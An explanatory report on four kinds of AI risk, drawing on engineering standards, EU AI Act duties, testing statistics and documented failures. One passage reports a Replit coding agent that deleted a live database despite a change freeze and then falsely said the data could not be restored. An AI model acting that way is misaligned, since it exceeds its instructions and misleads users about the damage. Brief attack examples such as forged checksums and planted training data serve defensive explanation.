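# Attacks, functional failures, side effects and opacity as four kinds of AI risk

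## The four kinds of risk and the terms needed to tell them apart

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people in different ways, and the differences matter to anyone who tests such a system, protects it or is legally responsible for it. One useful division has four kinds of risk: attacks, functional failures, side effects and opacity. The division combines distinctions that safety engineers, computer security specialists and policymakers drew separately, some long before today's AI systems existed, and no single document established it.

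An invented hospital shows the four side by side. Its wards use an AI system that reads each patient's pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level and laboratory results, computes a score every hour, and sounds an alarm when the score suggests that the patient is getting worse. Over two years, four things go wrong:

- An intruder on the hospital network alters the oxygen readings on their way from the bedside monitors to the system. A patient is short of oxygen, the system receives normal values, and no alarm sounds.
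- Nobody interferes, yet the system misses patients who take beta-blockers, drugs that hold the pulse down. The records from which it learned contained few such patients, and a slow pulse lowers their scores.
- The system catches the patients it should. After a year of good alarms the nurses look in on quiet patients less often than they used to, and a man whose only symptom is sudden confusion, which no monitor measures, lies unattended for hours.
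- An alarm sounds for a woman who looks well. The screen shows a score and nothing else. Her doctor asks the supplier what drove it, and the supplier cannot find out either.

The tampering is an attack, which is deliberate interference with an AI system, its data or its surroundings by someone who wants it to misbehave, leak information or stop. The missed patients on beta-blockers are a functional failure, in which nobody interferes but the system does not do what its makers intended under the conditions they intended it for. The nurses' lost habit is a side effect, an unwanted effect of a system that works as its makers intended. The unexplained alarm is a case of opacity, which means that the people who need to know how or why a system produced its output cannot find out. Misuse is separate from these four. A fraudster who has a chatbot write convincing letters uses a working system to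 harm others but does not attack the chatbot.

### Basic terms

Harm is damage that has happened. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, counts as harm undesirable effects on individuals, property, the environment, society and the outcome of a mission. On the ward, harm could be a patient's death or a patient receiving a drug she did not need.

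A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. This definition is close to the one in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper written for the security firm Trail of Bits to bring AI developers back to the vocabulary of safety engineering. If a hospital ward relies on an alarm that stays silent for patients on beta-blockers, the ward has a hazard even if no such patient has been harmed yet.

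Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) traces this pairing to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on safety. A display that freezes for one second every day fails often but does almost no harm, while an alarm that fails once in ten years, during a cardiac arrest, fails rarely but does severe harm. Khlaaf multiplies likelihood and severity into an index. In one example, the hazard is a language model whose text encodes bias that harms or benefits some groups more than others. Its severity is rated "critical" and its likelihood "occasional", meaning a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. Such scales are hard to fill in. Khlaaf calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem, because the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

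A threat is a possible hostile act against a system, and a vulnerability is the weakness it would exploit. For example, somebody might alter the oxygen readings, which is a threat even if nobody ever tries. The vulnerability is that the warning system accepts readings from any device on the network without checking the sender. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a threat as an adversary's goal, and some dependability engineers use the word for anything that can go wrong, hostile or not.

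The specification is the written or implied statement of what a system should do and under which conditions. The hospital's might require an alarm at least six hours before an adult on a general ward needs intensive care, in at least eight cases out of ten. A system could then miss two patients in ten without breaching the specification. It could even miss nearly everyone on beta-blockers and still comply, if it reached eight in ten overall. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) judge failure against what the system is for. They consider the written specification itself faulty if a service complies with it but users still find the service unacceptable. They acknowledge that failures can then be "subjective and disputable".

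Khlaaf warns against assuming that a system is safe because it does what its makers intended. An automated car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. Analysis of the collision hazard adds a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to speed up, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could always satisfy the lane requirement and still regularly break the safety requirement. Whether to call that a functional failure or a side effect depends on how much one takes the specification to imply, and people with money at stake will interpret it differently.

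Operating conditions are the settings, users and inputs for which the designers built and tested a system. Khlaaf calls them the operational design domain, a term borrowed from automated driving. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unfit for city streets or a storm. The hospital's system might be designed for adults on general wards, with readings at least every four hours. If the management switches it on in the children's ward, where healthy pulses are faster, the many false alarms there are not a functional failure in the strict sense, because the hospital took the system outside its operating conditions. Khlaaf argues that without a stated domain, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to work through, so each intended application needs its own assessment.

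### From fault to failure

Avižienis and colleagues use three terms to describe how a flaw turns into a failure. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the service users receive departs from correct service.

Suppose a programmer wants the hospital's system to keep running when a laboratory result is late, and writes a line of code that fills the gap with a normal value. This line is the fault, and it lies dormant as long as results arrive on time. One night the laboratory falls behind, the line runs, and the system stores a normal value for a patient whose real value is dangerous. The wrong value in memory is the error. If her other readings are bad enough, the score still crosses the threshold, the alarm sounds, and nobody outside the system notices the error. Otherwise the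 alarm stays silent, which is the failure. Because the night nurse plans the round from the list of alarms, the software's failure becomes a fault in the ward's work and starts the same chain there.

The two papers use the word "error" differently. Khlaaf follows an ISO vocabulary in which an error is the programmer's wrong decision, which can put a fault in the software, which can then cause a failure. In both papers, "fault" includes a flaw in the code, and "failure" is what people outside the system encounter. In systems that learn from data, there may be no faulty line of code. The fault behind the missed patients on beta-blockers, for example, lies in a collection of old records.

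### Safety and security

The older of the two distinctions behind the fourfold scheme is between safety and security, which differ in the direction of harm. Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, including people, nature and property, and security as preventing hostile surroundings from harming the system. In computing, security means protecting confidentiality (outsiders do not learn what they should not), integrity (nobody alters data or software without authority) and availability (the system works when people need it). Zhao takes the same distinction from the assurance researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, and *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) separates the two terms in much the same way.

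A system can be safe without being secure, and vice versa. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the examples of a car that drives safely under normal conditions but can be hacked remotely, and a medical AI system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of its biases.

A single incident can also involve both directions. In the hospital, the intruder first harms the system and, through it, the patient. Zhao describes how this can undo a careful safety argument. A manufacturer argues that its automated car has a mitigation for every hazard its engineers identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes the thresholds of the car's perception. The manufacturer's argument no longer holds, and reviewers who asked only whether the list of hazards was complete would not have foreseen this.

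Some of the confusion between safety and security comes from the words themselves. Spiekermann points out that German, Spanish and Swedish each use one word for both (*Sicherheit*, *seguridad* and *säkerhet*), and Zhao urges Chinese engineers to stop using *anquan* for both. English has two words, but its speakers do not use them consistently. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared definitions from the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications and found inconsistencies and overlaps. The British government opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with national security and criminal misuse at the core of its mission.

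### Malicious and non-malicious faults

The other distinction concerns intent. Avižienis and colleagues sort faults by eight criteria, including whether the fault arises during development or use, in hardware or software, and through nature or human action. The criteria give 256 possible combinations, of which they judged 31 likely. Their work dates back to a joint committee in 1980, but the class of intentional malicious faults was added only in a 1992 book, as dependability engineers came to see that a theory restricted to non-malicious faults covered only part of the problem.

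A malicious fault is one that somebody introduces in order to cause harm by halting the service, getting at confidential information or altering the system improperly. All other faults are non-malicious, including some that are intentional. Avižienis and colleagues divide the non-malicious faults of human origin into mistakes, which people make without being aware of them, and bad decisions, which are deliberate but wrong choices, often made to save money or keep up performance. The line of code that fills in missing laboratory values is a bad decision, because somebody wrote it deliberately but not to cause harm. People do most things to computers on purpose, so the test for an attack has to be whether someone meant to interfere.

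Intent and direction are usually linked, with malicious causes coming from outside the system and accidental ones from inside, but there are exceptions. An electrical surge that garbles the readings is external but accidental, while a developer who hides a trapdoor in the software is an adversary working from inside. Avižienis and colleagues write that "a malicious external fault is an attack". When applied to AI, the word should also cover the hostile developer and the outsider who plants false records in the training data before the system exists.

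Accidents and malice are also linked. An outside attack usually needs a vulnerability, and the typical vulnerability in the 2004 taxonomy is an innocent mistake, such as a program that never checks whether incoming data fits the memory set aside for it. Fewer mistakes give attackers fewer vulnerabilities to exploit, but the same safeguards do not necessarily work against both accidents and attacks.

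Lin and colleagues show why with a standard case from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a line where noise may corrupt it. She attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short value that anyone can compute from the message by a public recipe. Bob receives a message *m′*, computes CRC(*m′*) and compares the result with *S*. If noise has changed the message, the two values will almost certainly differ, and Bob asks Alice to send it again. But suppose an adversary, Eve, intercepts the message. She replaces it with her own, computes the new checksum by the same public recipe, and sends both to Bob, who finds that the two values match.

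As a simplified example, suppose the checksum for a patient's pulse reading is the last digit of the sum of the reading's digits. A pulse of 128 is sent with a checksum of 1, because 1 + 2 + 8 = 11. If interference changes 128 to 148, the digits add up to 13, so the receiver calculates a checksum of 3, which doesn't match the 1 it was sent, and rejects the reading. But an intruder who wants to hide the fast pulse can send 82 with a checksum of 0, because 8 + 2 = 10, and the receiver will accept it.

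To guard against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still change the message, but without the key she cannot compute the code for the new one. A longer checksum would not have stopped her, because she can study the check and work around it. Noise is not deliberate, so an engineer can measure how often it flips a digit and choose a check to match. The authentication code protects a reading only between the two holders of the key, so an intruder who has taken over the bedside monitor can send a false pulse reading with a valid code.

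### Three questions

Three questions generate the four kinds. Did someone intend to interfere? Did the system meet its specification? Can anyone tell?

If someone intended to interfere, the event is an attack, whatever else is true of it. If nobody did, and the system fell short of its specification under its operating conditions, it is a functional failure. If nobody interfered, the system met its specification and harm followed all the same, it is a side effect. For the events in the hospital the answers look like this:

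| Event | Did someone intend to interfere? | Did the system meet its specification? | Can anyone tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered oxygen readings | Yes | The software did; the system together with its data feed did not | Yes, by comparing the readings with the monitors |
| Missed patients on beta-blockers | No | No, if it was to work for all adults on the ward | Yes, by counting misses by medication |
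| Nurses check less often | No | Yes | Yes, from the nursing records |
| Unexplained alarm | Nobody knows | Nobody knows | No |

Opacity, in the bottom row, differs from the other three risks because it concerns what people can know about the cause of a harm, while intent and specification concern the cause itself. The unexplained alarm had a cause, but opacity keeps the doctor from finding out whether someone tampered with the data, the software has a defect, or the system picked up a real decline that the doctor could not yet see. Opacity can accompany an attack, a functional failure or a side effect, and it can also be present for years in a system that works well. It does harm of its own when someone has to act on an output, or wants to contest it, and nobody can give the reasons for it. It is also the first obstacle for investigators, who can answer the questions about intent and specification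 only where they can examine what happened.

### The EU AI Act in outline

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, attaches legal duties to several of these risks. According to the law firm Cooley, it binds providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it, as well as importers and distributors. The amended text compiled by Osborne Clarke (2026) covers providers anywhere in the world who place systems on the EU market. Most of the detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, a legal category with two branches. The first covers the uses listed in Annex III, which Arthur Cox, another law firm, gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The second covers AI systems that are products under the product-safety laws in Annex I, or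 safety components of such products; Lewis Silkin (2026) gives lifts, toys and medical devices as examples of these products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, so the later date applies to a hospital warning system that falls under the Act as a medical device. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment's preamble lists the risks that the high-risk requirements address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attacks by third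 parties, and lack of transparency. The list has no separate entry for the side effects of a system that works as intended.

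## Functional failures in normal operation

A system has a functional failure when it does not do what its specification requires, under its operating conditions and with nobody interfering. Reliability engineers define failure in much the same way. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) uses the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's definition, under which a system or component fails when it does not perform its expected function for a specified time under specified environmental conditions.

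A system can fail by performing its function at the wrong time. An automatic emergency brake, for example, has failed if it engages only after the car has hit a pedestrian.

Functional failures can come about in several ways:

- A part breaks, for example when a solder joint in the camera cracks. This is a random hardware fault. Nobody can predict when one particular camera will fail, but its maker can measure how many in a million fail each year.
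- The designers made a mistake, and every copy of the system contains it. This is a systematic fault. ISO 12489, a reliability standard quoted in Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, describes systematic failures as ones that occur consistently under particular conditions. Software that treats a missing distance reading as zero will do so in every car, every time a reading is missing.
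- Nothing is broken and the software runs as its programmers wrote it, but the system performs too weakly for some of the conditions it meets.

In systems that learn from data, systematic faults are hard to distinguish from weak performance. If a training set contains few pedestrians in the rain, one engineer may call the gap a design mistake and another a performance limit. Avižienis and colleagues use "fault" broadly and would apply it to this gap, but vehicle engineers use the word more narrowly and have a separate standard for weak performance.

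### The road-vehicle standards

The International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in vehicles. It covers random hardware failures and systematic failures, including those in software. According to the British standards body BSI, the scope of the 2011 edition excluded nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is wrong with it.

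ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), or ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has malfunctioned. They result from functional insufficiencies in either performance (a camera's range is too short in fog) or the specification (it doesn't require the car to recognise people lying in the road). The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults covered by ISO 26262.

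Harm from a gap in the specification can count as either a functional failure or a side effect, depending on how much one takes the specification to imply.

A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO/SAE, 2021), covers attacks. ISO wrote it jointly with the vehicle engineers' association SAE, and it sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk from a vehicle's concept to its decommissioning.

A hypothetical car illustrates what each of the three standards covers. It relies on one forward camera, approaches a pedestrian at 50 kilometres an hour and does not brake.

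A car's camera can break and keep sending the same picture of an empty road. Under ISO 26262, engineers should expect cameras to break and build in a check, such as a counter that must change with every picture. According to workshop slides from the engineering association IEEE, the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than the time in which the fault could lead to a hazardous event. If the car tests the camera every 50 milliseconds, waits for three failed tests, and needs another 100 milliseconds to switch off the function that uses the camera and warn the driver, the whole process takes 250 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about three and a half metres in that time.

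A car can fail to brake for a pedestrian even when its camera works and every hardware check passes. For example, heavy rain may blur the picture, so that the neural network, a program that learned from examples to recognise pedestrians, gives a pedestrian a score of 0.4. The software brakes only at 0.6 or above, so the car does not brake. This failure falls under ISO 21448, under which the rain is a triggering condition. The engineers can add radar, collect more training pictures taken in rain, or keep the function switched off when it rains hard.

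In the last version, someone sends false pictures of an empty road over the car's internal network. These may be identical to the broken camera's pictures, but a counter that detects the broken camera will not detect an attacker who also forges the count.

| Why the car did not brake | Type of cause | Standard | Would a second identical camera help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera broke | Random hardware fault | ISO 26262 | Usually, since both rarely break at once |
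| Rain hid the pedestrian | Weak performance | ISO 21448 | Hardly, since the rain blurs both pictures |
| Someone sent false pictures | Attack | ISO/SAE 21434 | Only if the attacker cannot reach both |

### When a hazard gets a low rating

Engineers who apply ISO 26262 rate each hazard by its severity (S0 to S3), its exposure, or how often the situation arises (E1 to E4), and its controllability, or how well the driver can avoid harm (C0 to C3). Together these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. A life-threatening hazard in a common situation that the driver can hardly control (S3, E4, C3) is rated D. An equally severe hazard in a rare situation that the driver can easily control (S3, E2, C1) is rated only "QM", for quality management, and the special safety requirements do not apply.

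In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm warn against reading QM as "harmless". They examined a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads that an AI component classifies as suitable. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, the ISO 26262 analysis rated unintended activation as QM. But if the component wrongly accepts a road, the driver lets go of the wheel where the car still needs steering. The ISO 21448 analysis of the same function found possible severe injuries (S2) and a situation that drivers can normally, though not always, control (C2). These ratings required a further look at the remaining risk, and the team added a requirement for diverse sensing to keep the function on suitable roads.

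This is a worked example, not a record of accidents, and it assumes that the remaining risk was too high in order to show what would follow. It still shows why an AI component can need attention that a fault-based rating would not prompt.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither of the two safety standards explicitly mentions neural networks. ISO filled part of this gap in December 2024 by publishing ISO/PAS 8800.

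ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It also covers systems that ISO 21448 leaves out because they don't need to perceive their surroundings, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to improve performance. The document contains few detailed product requirements because AI uses vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Instead, developers must argue why the AI part of their particular project is safe enough and support that argument with evidence about data, testing and operation.

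Different standards can apply to different parts of a single system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 governs the trained model, while ISO 26262 still governs an ordinary program that cleans up the data before the model receives it.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the older standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the standard therefore assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that there is no settled way to do this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. A developer could then meet every target for the pedestrian detector without knowing whether meeting them makes the car safe.

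### Risk as an average over inputs

In normal operation nobody chooses the inputs in order to cause harm, so engineers can judge a system by its average loss over the inputs it meets:

*R* = Σ *p*(*x*) · *L*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that input *x* comes up in use, and *L*(*x*) is the expected loss when it does. This is the average-case view of risk. An attacker would look for the worst input, and a low average loss offers little protection against that.

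A system's average accuracy depends on its inputs as well as the system itself. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with the proportions reversed measures 86%. Both testers worked correctly, but neither figure describes the program's accuracy in Germany, which would be 90.7% because there are roughly three dogs for every four cats.

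When a car's pedestrian detector fails, people can die. Suppose it misses one pedestrian in 100,000 in ordinary weather and one in 1,000 in heavy rain, and 5% of its encounters with pedestrians happen in heavy rain. The average is 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 6 misses per 100,000 encounters. Heavy rain accounts for 84% of the misses. If the maker then sells the car in a city where 15% of encounters happen in heavy rain, the average rises to about 16 per 100,000, although nothing in the car has changed.

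Losses also differ in size. If a car's needless stop counts as a loss of 1 and a missed pedestrian as 10,000, needless stops in 1 of every 1,000 encounters add 0.001 to the expected loss per encounter, while misses in 6 of every 100,000 add 0.6. Error rates alone would make the needless stops look like the bigger problem because they are more frequent. The figure of 10,000 can't be derived from the expected-loss formula and depends on a judgement about what a life is worth compared with an inconvenience.

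### What a clean test proves

A system that passes *n* tests without a failure may still have a failure rate above zero, but low enough that no failure happened to occur during testing. The "rule of three" gives a plausible upper limit for that rate.

If each test fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

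(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000. For a system that people use 100,000 times a day, that still allows 100 failures a day. The table shows how likely a clean test would be at different true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Failures per day at 100,000 uses | Chance that 3,000 tests are all clean |
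|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 200 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 97% |

The 3,000 tests give good evidence against 200 failures a day and almost none against 10. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the testers would need 300,000 tests without a failure, and to bring it down to one a year, about 110 million. One failure among the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000, or roughly 160 a day.

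*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains what a 95% bound on the failure rate means: if the true rate were any higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5%. This is easily misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian method, which starts from an estimate of how likely the various failure rates were before the test.

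The rule also depends on several assumptions that tests of AI systems often break.

- The tests must be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 3,000 of them in 100 seconds, but if they all show the same street and the same three pedestrians, they are worth far fewer than 3,000 tests.
- The test inputs must come up as often as they do in real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calls these frequencies the operational profile.
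- The testers must notice failures when they happen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that a treatment had no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.
- The developers must not have used the same tests to improve the system. If they adjust it until all 3,000 come out clean, the result says little about the next input.

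The bound no longer applies when conditions change. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 clean tests took place in heavy rain. For heavy rain alone, the rule gives 3/150, so the system could be missing one pedestrian in 50. In a rainy season, when half of all encounters happen in heavy rain, the overall rate could be one in 100, ten times the original bound. The bound also stops applying after a software update, because the 3,000 tests were run on the old version.

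### Does failure-mode analysis work for AI?

Since testing can't rule out rare failures, engineers also try to foresee them. A common method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). A failure mode is a way an item can fail to do its job. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* gives the example of a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute. It can fail by delivering nothing, too little, too much, or an amount that fluctuates too widely. For each mode, the engineers work out what would happen to the rest of the plant, and often estimate how likely the mode is.

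Khlaaf argues that this method suits AI badly. It comes from hardware, where engineers know what each part should do and have measured how often it breaks. The method examines one part at a time, so it misses failures that arise from how parts interact. Software does not wear out, and its failures are systematic. If two processes change the same stored value at the wrong moment, the cause is the design, which a table of breakdown rates would not reveal. With machine learning, engineers cannot predict how the system will behave even when they know its design.

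A systematic weakness can still have a measurable failure rate, so Khlaaf goes too far in considering it technically infeasible to measure the safety of software through random failures. A car's detector might miss every pedestrian in a grey coat in heavy rain, while grey coats and rain turn up at random. Anyone who tests the car on a representative sample of journeys can estimate how often the combination occurs, but they can't learn from that estimate that grey coats are the problem.

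Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, studied an AI component that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the battery may overcharge, overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. The researchers took the usual failure modes of a sensor from ISO 26262: a signal out of range, a constant offset, a signal stuck at a plausible value, and oscillation. They then assigned each of the standard's safety measures for sensors either to the AI component or to a simpler program that monitors it, to identify which failure modes the AI component has to deal with. They think engineers can reuse or adapt FMEA and similar techniques for AI.

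The battery is a favourable case because the output is one number and physics limits what it can be. A pedestrian detector can also fail in ways that engineers can list. It can miss someone, report someone who is not there, or place someone a metre too far to the left. Engineers can trace how each mistake affects the braking, but they cannot use the list to predict which pedestrians the detector will miss, or how often. Khlaaf's objection therefore applies to using FMEA to find causes and probabilities, but not to using it to trace consequences. Khlaaf also accepts FMEA as a check on components within a wider analysis of the system.

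For that wider analysis, Khlaaf points to Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), as do Abbaspour and colleagues. Analysts start from an unsafe action, such as "the car does not brake while a pedestrian is in its path", and look for every way the whole system of sensors, software, driver and road could produce it. The same analysis covers a broken camera, heavy rain and a driver who trusts the brake too much. An annex to ISO/PAS 8800 includes an STPA example. The method relies on people to think of the causes, so tests are still needed.

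### Four documented failures

In Arkansas, an algorithm used questionnaire answers to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would receive under a public health programme. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reports that many people lost a large share of their hours although their health had not changed. A lawsuit forced an inspection, which showed that the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. The results were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Neither the agency nor the supplier had found the error, despite continuing complaints.

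The fault was systematic, so running the program again would have produced the same wrong answers. Working out a small random sample of cases by hand could have exposed it. If 19% of results are wrong, a sample of 20 has about a 98% chance of including at least one error.

A model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, performed poorly at giving early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At the alarm threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It raised alarms in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the stays with an alarm involved sepsis.

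The researchers also measured how well the model ranked patients, using the probability that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. They found 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The study covered a single hospital system, and results depend on how one defines the onset of sepsis. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe an earlier version, but they show how much a supplier's reported performance can differ from the performance a hospital sees in use.

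Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that such cases point to a mistake in public debate, where people discuss whether an AI system is fair or ethical and take for granted that it works. They sort failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and failures of communication, in which a supplier overstates what a product can do. No amount of testing or extra data will help with an impossible task. If a face does not reveal whether someone is a criminal, a program meant to detect criminality from faces cannot meet its specification. The paper's examples show that products fail in all these ways, but not how often. Its category of failures after deployment also includes hostile manipulation, which this report counts as an attack.

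A fix can also fail. In November 2025, the school district of Austin, Texas, wrote to the robotaxi company Waymo that its driverless cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. The district said at least five of these incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the software. In December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles. No part had broken and nobody had interfered with the cars. Because every car ran the same software, the original flaw and whatever the first update left uncorrected affected the whole fleet.

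AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, can do damage before anyone has checked their output. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, but by his published account the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. It then produced a message that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

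An agent's specification includes the instructions users give it while it works, so ignoring the freeze was a functional failure. The false message matters for planning safeguards because a report from the system that failed is poor evidence of what happened or what can still be repaired.

### How to assess the risk

The Epic study suggests the most important step, which is to test the system where people will use it. A hospital or company can first run it on real cases without anyone acting on the results, then compare its output with what happened. If the test cases have the wrong proportions, testers can partly correct for this with Wiesbrock's arithmetic, by measuring accuracy for each group of inputs and weighting it by how common the group is in real use. This works only for groups that someone has thought to separate. Otherwise the average hides weaknesses like the one with beta-blockers,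 and biased outputs can go unnoticed in the same way.

Testers can use hazard analysis to decide which conditions to focus on. If it identifies heavy rain as a danger, they should run far more than 5% of their tests in heavy rain and correct the proportions afterwards. They can also use fault injection, in which they hold a signal at a fixed value, flip single bits in the data or add noise, and observe how the system responds. The results cover only the disturbances they chose and don't show how often those occur.

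Conditions change after a system goes into use. Electric scooters appear on the roads, a hospital changes its laboratory equipment, or a new disease changes the mix of patients. Skoglund and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor whether the assumptions behind the training data still hold. Checking the inputs is quick, and a sudden rise in pictures unlike those in the training set is visible the same day. But unusual inputs don't always lead to errors, and the error rate can rise even when the inputs look normal, so someone also has to compare the system's outputs with actual outcomes.

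That comparison is slow when there are few events. Suppose a system normally misses 20% of the events it should catch, and there are 50 such events a month. It will miss ten in an average month, and chance alone will often produce 12 or 13 misses. A month with 20 misses would be a strong sign of a problem, but a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 25% could take many months to confirm.

### Safeguards

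The simplest safeguard is to limit use. A maker can switch off a driving function in heavy rain or restrict it to mapped roads, and Replit could have denied its agent access to live data. Such a limit helps only if something reliably detects when the system has left its permitted conditions. In the hands-off driving example, the AI component that performed this check was the source of the hazard.

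A system that has to keep running needs a fallback. In the battery study, a simple monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the AI component's estimate before the battery overheats. Engineers sometimes call this a safety cage. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar monitor, which brings the vehicle into a safe state when an AI component fails without any error message. With this design, engineers need to prove the strictest requirements only for the monitor, which is simple enough to verify. However, Skoglund and colleagues add that the monitor must be able to catch every dangerous failure of the AI component. Otherwise the AI component still has to meet some of the safety requirements itself. Checking voltage and temperature may be enough for a battery, but it is hard to think of a simple program that could detect when a pedestrian detector has missed someone.

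Redundancy means having more than one component for the same job. If two sensors fail independently, each once in 1,000 times, they fail together only once in a million times. But if a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects both, they fail together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often. ISO calls this a common cause failure. Two copies of the same neural network provide poor redundancy because they were trained on the same data and will tend to miss the same pedestrians. A camera and a radar provide better redundancy because their weaknesses differ more.

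Some failures will occur despite these measures, so the provider must be able to withdraw or correct the system. A software recall can be a remote update, which reaches a whole fleet within days. The updated system then needs new tests because, as the Waymo case shows, the update may not fix the failure.

People harmed by a wrong result need a way to contest it. Hoffmann recommends that the organisation using the system offer a complaints procedure with human review, since many people cannot afford to go to court. In Arkansas, such a procedure would have helped the people affected. It would probably also have revealed the error sooner, if someone had compared the complaints and noticed how many came from people with the same conditions.

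### Accuracy and robustness under the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. The article calls on the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no figure for "appropriate".

Providers must state a system's accuracy, and the metric they used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Epic case illustrates why a hospital should ask which patients the accuracy figure is based on.

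The Act requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise in the system or in its surroundings. It mentions redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this robustness. Some systems continue to learn after release, and their outputs can end up in their training data. Providers of such systems must reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later ones.

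Under other articles, providers must monitor how their systems perform after the sale, and must correct, withdraw, disable or recall any that do not comply. Deployers must monitor the systems they use, following the instructions.

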